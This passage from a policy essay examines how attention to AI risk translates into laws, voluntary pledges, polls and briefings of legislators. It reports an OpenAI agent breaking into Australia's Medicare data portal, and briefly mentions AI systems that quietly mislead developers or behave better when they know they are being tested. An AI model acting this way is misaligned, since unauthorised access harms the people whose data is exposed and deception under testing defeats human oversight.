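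New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Developers will have to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. But the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

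### Federal attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill and failed. Some of the pressure for a moratorium came from the states. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed one of the country's major AI laws in 2024, but Kraus reports that a year later he supported a federal moratorium.

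In December 2025, Trump bypassed Congress with an executive order that set up a Justice Department group to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later. A federal statute is a more serious threat because it could override state laws. Disagreement over whether federal law should do that held up the oil spill law for 14 years, and it could delay a federal AI law too, because companies have most to gain from a national standard if it replaces the state ones. With Democrats taking over Congress in January, Hashim expects the states to keep more of their freedom to regulate AI.

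### Australia after the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an AI agent developed by OpenAI broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It reached public and non-public files, according to iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent*. The government learned of the breach only in September. Within weeks, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament, Lexie White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

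On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that Australia would set up a regulator for the companies that build the most advanced models. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), these companies would have to allow independent evaluation, maintain security controls throughout development and use, and quickly notify the government of incidents. The regulator could impose significant penalties.

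This is a strong reaction to a breach whose direct effects Albanese called minor. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government was already preparing national AI standards and had an AI Safety Institute that could carry out the evaluations. Australia had been part of the international network of safety institutes since 2024. An earlier wave of attention had therefore left behind the body that the government now wants to use, and Downs thought the cycle could do some good in this way.

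The plan also addresses what went wrong more directly than the American reorganisation after September 11 did. OpenAI took months to tell the government, and the new rules would require quick notification. The rules may still be modelled too closely on this one incident. A company can report a break-in once it notices it, but developers might not notice that an AI system was quietly misleading them.

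None of this is law yet. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it commissioned after the breach, but some of them commit it to very little. According to Xinhua, one is to "consider" compulsory reporting of misaligned behaviour. Information Age reports that another is for agencies to "consider options" for reforming criminal law, including a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people qualified to test the models.

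New laws were due to start in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026). Parliament will probably have to debate them months after news coverage of the breach has ended, unless another incident revives it.

### The Paris Call

The day before Albanese's announcement, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. He had promoted investment at a Paris summit in February 2025, and Kraus notes that Britain and the United States refused to sign even that summit's statement. The new declaration named loss of control among the main risks and said that no state or company can manage these risks alone (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026).

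The companies that signed promised to be able to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. They also promised to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They recognised "the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements" for incidents and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help, which is much weaker than Australia's planned requirement to notify the government. The declaration sets no common limits on risk, and the French think tank CeSIA complained that it lacked teeth, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

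The version on the Canadian government's website, Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists six countries and ten companies and describes the declaration as still open to new endorsements. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits one company, Sakana AI.

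Even nine countries are far fewer than the 28 that signed the Bletchley declaration. The United States and China signed in 2023 but did not sign in Paris, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Google and Meta, which had made safety commitments at Seoul in 2024, did not sign either. Rivalry between the two countries and between the companies explains the missing signatures better than a lack of attention does, because alarm about AI was at least as high in the autumn of 2026 as it had been three years earlier.

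Voluntary promises can also expire. At the Munich Security Conference in 2024, leading AI companies pledged to limit the risks AI posed to elections. Kraus found that the pledge expired at the end of that year and that the next conference made no effort to replace it. The Paris Call has no expiry date, but no regulator enforces it.

### Kept, weakened and repealed

The table sorts the main measures by their current status, with a separate label for those that no government has yet put into law.

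| Measure | Date | Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | October 2023 | Repealed | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| British safety institute | November 2023 | Kept | Renamed, with fewer subjects |
| US safety institute | November 2023 | Weakened | Renamed, with a duty to resist foreign regulation |
| EU AI Act: most powerful models | In force August 2024 | Kept | Companies' duties began in August 2025 |
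| EU AI Act: high-risk uses | In force August 2024 | Weakened | The Commission sought delays of a year or more |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Never law | SB 53 replaced it |
| California's SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Kept | Took effect in January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Kept, after weakening | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Australia's safeguards | Announced November 2026 | Not yet law | Legislation due from 2027 |
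| Paris Call | November 2026 | Voluntary | Open to more signatures |

Biden signed an executive order partly because Congress was not going to pass a law. The order came faster than the other measures but was the easiest to undo, since a single person could revoke it, and it is the only one that a government has repealed outright. Laws passed by legislatures have lasted, though none is old enough to have faced a hostile majority.

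Attention to AI risk seems to have produced a good deal of transparency but much less government control over companies. Most of the rules that lasted are process regulation in Casper and colleagues' sense, meaning that they require companies to write plans, run tests and report incidents. Provisions that would have let a state stop a company from releasing a model were lost when SB 1047 failed. The EU's AI Act is the main exception, since the Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model.

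The American record gives some support to both sides of the argument about quiet politics. Trump revoked Biden's executive order, while SB 53, which drew less attention, survived, as Leicht would expect. But SB 53 was also closer to what companies wanted, as Culpepper would expect. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because a president can't revoke a state law, however much attention it drew when it passed.

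The timing fits the attention argument only loosely. California and New York passed their laws in 2025, when the international summits had turned away from safety and fear of extinction was still recovering from its low. Their legislators had proposals left over from the earlier alarm and majorities willing to vote for them. The attention of 2023 probably helped circulate those proposals, so it may have contributed to the laws even though it came too early to get them passed.

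## Would better information change what governments do?

New information can change what a government does. Australia's government announced new rules about two months after it learned of the Medicare breach, but that information came with a scandal. Researchers and campaigners can usually offer only reports and briefings, and whether these help depends on what an official already knows and believes. She may never have heard that AI could cause a catastrophe, she may have heard the warnings and found them unconvincing, or she may accept them but not know which measure would reduce the danger.

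| What the official lacks | Evidence that would reveal it | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the risk | She can't describe the warning when someone asks an open question about AI | A short briefing |
| Belief in the risk | She describes the warning accurately but thinks it very unlikely to come true | Stronger evidence, or a messenger she trusts |
| A remedy | She thinks the danger serious but can't name a measure she supports or say who should act | Proposals that specialists have tested |

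If an official can describe the danger, takes it seriously and supports a particular measure but still does nothing, she already has enough information. She may lack time or fear losing votes. Segerie's levels for policymakers run from awareness to belief to action, and leave out officials who are convinced of the danger but don't know which measure to support. There may be many of them, because the evidence dilemma makes it hard for anyone to say which measures work.

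### What voters know and believe

*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 58% of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI and that 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The figures come from a survey of 1,000 registered voters that Bryson Gillette, a public affairs and communications firm, conducted in late September 2026 and published on its own website. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 call for a pause, had published *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025), a similar survey by the same firm.

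The 2026 survey described superintelligent AI as "smarter than humans at nearly everything" and gave science, strategy and persuasion as examples. Anyone who accepts that definition has a good reason to doubt that people could control such a system. The survey therefore shows how voters react to a one-sentence description of superintelligence, but not how many had already heard of it. To measure that, pollsters would have to ask about awareness before giving the definition.

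People can also worry about a possibility without thinking it likely. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, most adults said they were concerned about human survival. But in a June poll of 3,008 registered voters, described in The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), only 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely. The summer's disclosures came between the two polls, but the different questions probably explain most of the gap.

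The June poll is the best evidence that something other than a lack of information keeps AI low among the public's priorities. Only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but left it out of their top two, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely. About 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two, so most of the 6% probably had other reasons, such as jobs.

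Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives. Voters in the poll opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where workers are already most exposed to AI. Some respondents may also have called extinction likely without giving it much thought. Either way, telling these voters that AI might kill everyone would only repeat what they already say they believe.

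Voters are much less sure about remedies. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), 65% of respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and only 1% weren't sure. But when the pollsters asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 33% weren't sure.

People's choice of remedy also depends on which ones a pollster describes. In *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, 57% of voters supported banning a local data centre when the alternative was one with no AI-specific rules. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative came with mandatory safeguards. A campaign that only warns people of a danger may build support for a cruder measure than they would choose if they knew of others.

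### Which warnings make people act

If many people already believe the warnings, campaigners need to know what would make them act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which would make people most likely to take action such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

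Each respondent answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. A typical message came up three or four times per person. This method forces people to choose between messages, whereas respondents who rate messages one at a time can call all of them important.

Jobs ranked first on average and children second, with weapons of mass destruction some way behind. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Mental health's low score came largely from one message, about a chatbot therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without it, respondents would have picked the mental health messages as best and worst about equally often.

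This result concerns motivation more than knowledge. Trippenbach and colleagues did not measure whether respondents had heard of these dangers or believed in them. Someone sure that AI will cause human extinction could still find a message about jobs more likely to make her write to her representative. The method also only compares messages with one another, so one theme has to come last even if all six work. Hoes and Gilardi, after all, found that headlines about catastrophe did make people more concerned about it.

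Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations, two of which are also about motivation. People avoid reminders of death, and they engage less with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. The third explanation is a misunderstanding. Most people underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, so forecasts of rapid progress in AI sound unrealistic to them. Teaching might help, but even highly educated people who know about this bias still show it. The researchers acknowledge that they infer all three explanations from research in other fields and have no direct evidence that they apply to AI.

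Jobs may not be the best subject for a campaign, even though they won the test. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Respondents in the test were also only saying what might move them to act, which is much easier than acting.

Trippenbach and colleagues think that campaigns on nearer harms could still reduce the risk of catastrophe. A public angry about chatbots that harm children might demand safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which would also apply to more dangerous systems. They admit that such a campaign could achieve only age limits for chatbots. To avoid this, somebody has to know which measures would cover both kinds of harm and propose them while people are angry. The people drafting the law would need to know a lot about AI, even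 if the public pressing for it didn't.

### What officials know

Some politicians evidently have not heard the warnings. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, reports in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that its staff often meet lawmakers who had never heard of the risks and who leave as supporters. One of its advisers, García Martínez (2025), recounts in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* briefing more than 70 members of the UK Parliament and the devolved legislatures between late 2024 and May 2025. According to García Martínez, one in three then publicly backed a statement that recognises a risk of extinction from AI and calls for regulation of the most advanced systems.

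If a politician becomes a supporter after an hour or so with a campaigner, lack of awareness was probably the main thing holding her back. However, lawmakers who agree to a meeting about AI may already be more open to the subject than their colleagues, and they risk little by signing a statement. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026) reports 125 signatories after 16 months, two debates in the Lords and a proposed amendment to a government bill. That is a lot for about three full-time advisers, but none of it is a law. ControlAI could better measure the effect of its outreach by choosing at random which lawmakers to approach first and comparing them with those it has not yet approached.

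American security officials, by contrast, seem well aware of the danger, and many are persuaded of it. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 practitioners, 87% of whom work or have worked for the US government. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%. Estimates varied widely, with the middle half running from 15% to 75%, but 87% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. Of those who gave both an estimate of the risk of catastrophe and the level of risk they personally found acceptable, 61% rated the risk at or above that level.

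These practitioners knew of no institutional mechanism for acting on a sign that people were losing control of an AI system. When they named the biggest gaps in defences against AI threats, 59% chose the speed of response and 48% chose legal and regulatory frameworks. One respondent wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." In the foreword, Jack Shanahan, a retired general, and Philip Reiner, who runs the institute that conducted the survey, conclude that reaching the right verdict has not been enough to make institutions act.

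The survey has a few weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute supported it, and people willing to answer more than 70 questions about AI are probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues are. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the survey closed on 15 July, just before the news about OpenAI and Hugging Face, so that news can't explain the answers. But the survey opened soon after the release of Mythos, when AI was already in the news.

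### Emailing 7,300 legislators

To test whether information affects officials, researchers need to give it to some of them at random. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes such an experiment. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Each legislator got one of six messages, chosen at random, with an invitation to a webinar on AI that December.

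Some messages told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition system misidentified him. Others gave expert information with a fact sheet. The researchers also varied which aspect of AI the messages emphasised. Some focused on the economy and competition with China, and others on social and ethical effects. A control group received only basic information about the think tank and a link to its website.

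Schiff and Schiff counted legislators as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Stories raised engagement by 30% relative to the control message, so if 10 in 100 legislators had responded to the control, 13 would have responded to a story. Expert information did about as well. Legislators in both parties engaged about as much with messages about AI's harms as with messages about its economic promise, which is mildly encouraging for people worried about AI.

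But a click doesn't show that anyone read the page, and the person who clicked may have been an aide. Attending a webinar doesn't show that a legislator learned anything, believed it, or later voted differently. The experiment also didn't compare informed legislators with uninformed ones on any bill. It took place a year before ChatGPT, when AI was unfamiliar to most legislators. The examples in the messages were not about catastrophe.

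Clicks measure attention, but they don't show whether information changes the positions legislators take. Experiments on other subjects have studied both. In Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention*, legislators opened fact sheets about substance use significantly more often when the sender included a personal story. *Limits of Lobbying* reports four experiments across two state legislatures, in which policy expertise from lobbyists had no detectable influence on the positions legislators took in public, but the same expertise did have an influence when a legislative staffer provided it.

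Information can change officials' positions, at least on some state bills, but officials seem to discount it when it comes from somebody paid to persuade them. AI companies have much of the best information about their own models, and campaign groups do much of the briefing on catastrophic risk. Legislators may treat both as lobbyists. If so, a few technical experts on a legislature's own staff could influence legislators more than a larger number of outside reports.

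### What experts can tell them

An official who does find time to ask the experts will get an uncertain answer. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In spring 2026, the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour.

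The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert's best guess for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

A busy official might hear "2050" and conclude that the problem can wait. But someone who held exactly these median views would put the chance of AGI by 2039 at:

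0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20

A one-in-five chance within 13 years is a good reason to start preparing now, and the chance by 2050 would be 40%. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed national security practitioners, and 63% expected "AGI-like" systems by 2032. Some of the difference between the two groups' answers may come from how each defined what it was forecasting, but an official could easily take the answers for a flat contradiction.

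Forecasts about AI also go out of date quickly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the length of the longest software tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they take a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Mythos had reached 3.1 hours.

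Better information could make people less afraid of some AI risks and more afraid of others. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The public's median was 35%. The median expert gave a much lower chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100: 10% if AI progressed rapidly and 2% if it progressed slowly. After reading these forecasts, a voter who thinks extinction is likely might worry less about extinction and more about a smaller disaster. A 10% chance of losing a tenth of humanity would still justify a great deal of government effort.

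Experts could make their disagreements easier to follow. The podcast guests Koçak and colleagues studied left about a third of their claims about causes unstated, compared with about 9% of their claims about current facts. A legislator listening to them would hear the facts they largely agree on and miss much of the dispute. Asking each witness what would have to happen for their forecast to come true might be more useful than asking for another summary of what AI can do.

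### Attention and knowledge together

Learning about AI takes time. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts who already knew the subject spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the panel's first three surveys. A legislator starting from nothing would need much longer, and she can't tell whether the effort is worthwhile until she has made some of it. Officials who are short of time may therefore never learn enough to see a reason to make time.

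Schiff and Schiff's email experiment fits this account. Legislators in states that had not yet passed laws on AI were significantly more likely to engage, so there was demand for information where it was probably scarcest. But legislators with more staff and longer sessions engaged much more than those whose legislatures meet for a month or so a year. If knowledge were all that was missing, we would expect the legislators with the fewest staff to want free help most.

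Clear evidence can also attract attention by itself. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that AI safety specialists already knew in theory that models could behave as they did in the incidents of summer 2026. After those incidents happened to real companies, a House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. Similarly, Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters and the Bletchley summit, and rose only in August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

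Evidence probably works like this only when people can understand it without much study. A break-in at a company needs little explanation. An experiment showing that a model behaves better when it recognises that it is being tested may be more relevant to the risk of catastrophe, but would mean little to someone who doesn't know how companies test their models. Some forecasters on the Institute's panel expected smaller disasters to bring in protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. That would require the smaller disasters to resemble the large one closely enough for officials to learn the right lesson.

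Public attention doesn't necessarily direct officials to the harms either. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared about 4.9 million public tweets about AI with 1,477 from members of Congress between 2017 and 2019. When the public discussed AI in general or its economic side more, members of Congress tended to follow, but they didn't when the public discussed its ethical implications. Schiff cautions that the method can only hint at causation. Catastrophe was also a much smaller part of the debate in those years.

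An experiment could distinguish a shortage of attention from a shortage of knowledge. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, randomly assigned state legislators to receive research on pending proposals. Researchers could repeat this with AI bills, randomly assigning offices to receive research, money for an extra staff member, both, or neither.

Suppose some legislative offices receive research on AI risk, some receive extra staff, some receive both and some receive neither. To use invented numbers, suppose 4% of the offices with neither sponsor an AI safety bill, compared with 6% of those with only research and 6% of those with only extra staff. If the two worked independently, about 8% of the offices with both should sponsor one. If 20% did, that would show that each is of little use without the other. If only research made a difference, the limit would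 be knowledge, whereas if only extra staff did, the limit would be attention. If neither made a difference, even together, the explanation would more likely be lobbying, party loyalty or fear of losing votes.

AI incidents could provide another test like Eisensee and Strömberg's on disaster relief. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state whether or not newspapers cover them, so officials will learn of an incident even when a war or an election dominates the news. If officials investigate incidents from those busy periods less often than equally serious ones from quiet weeks, a lack of information can't explain the difference.
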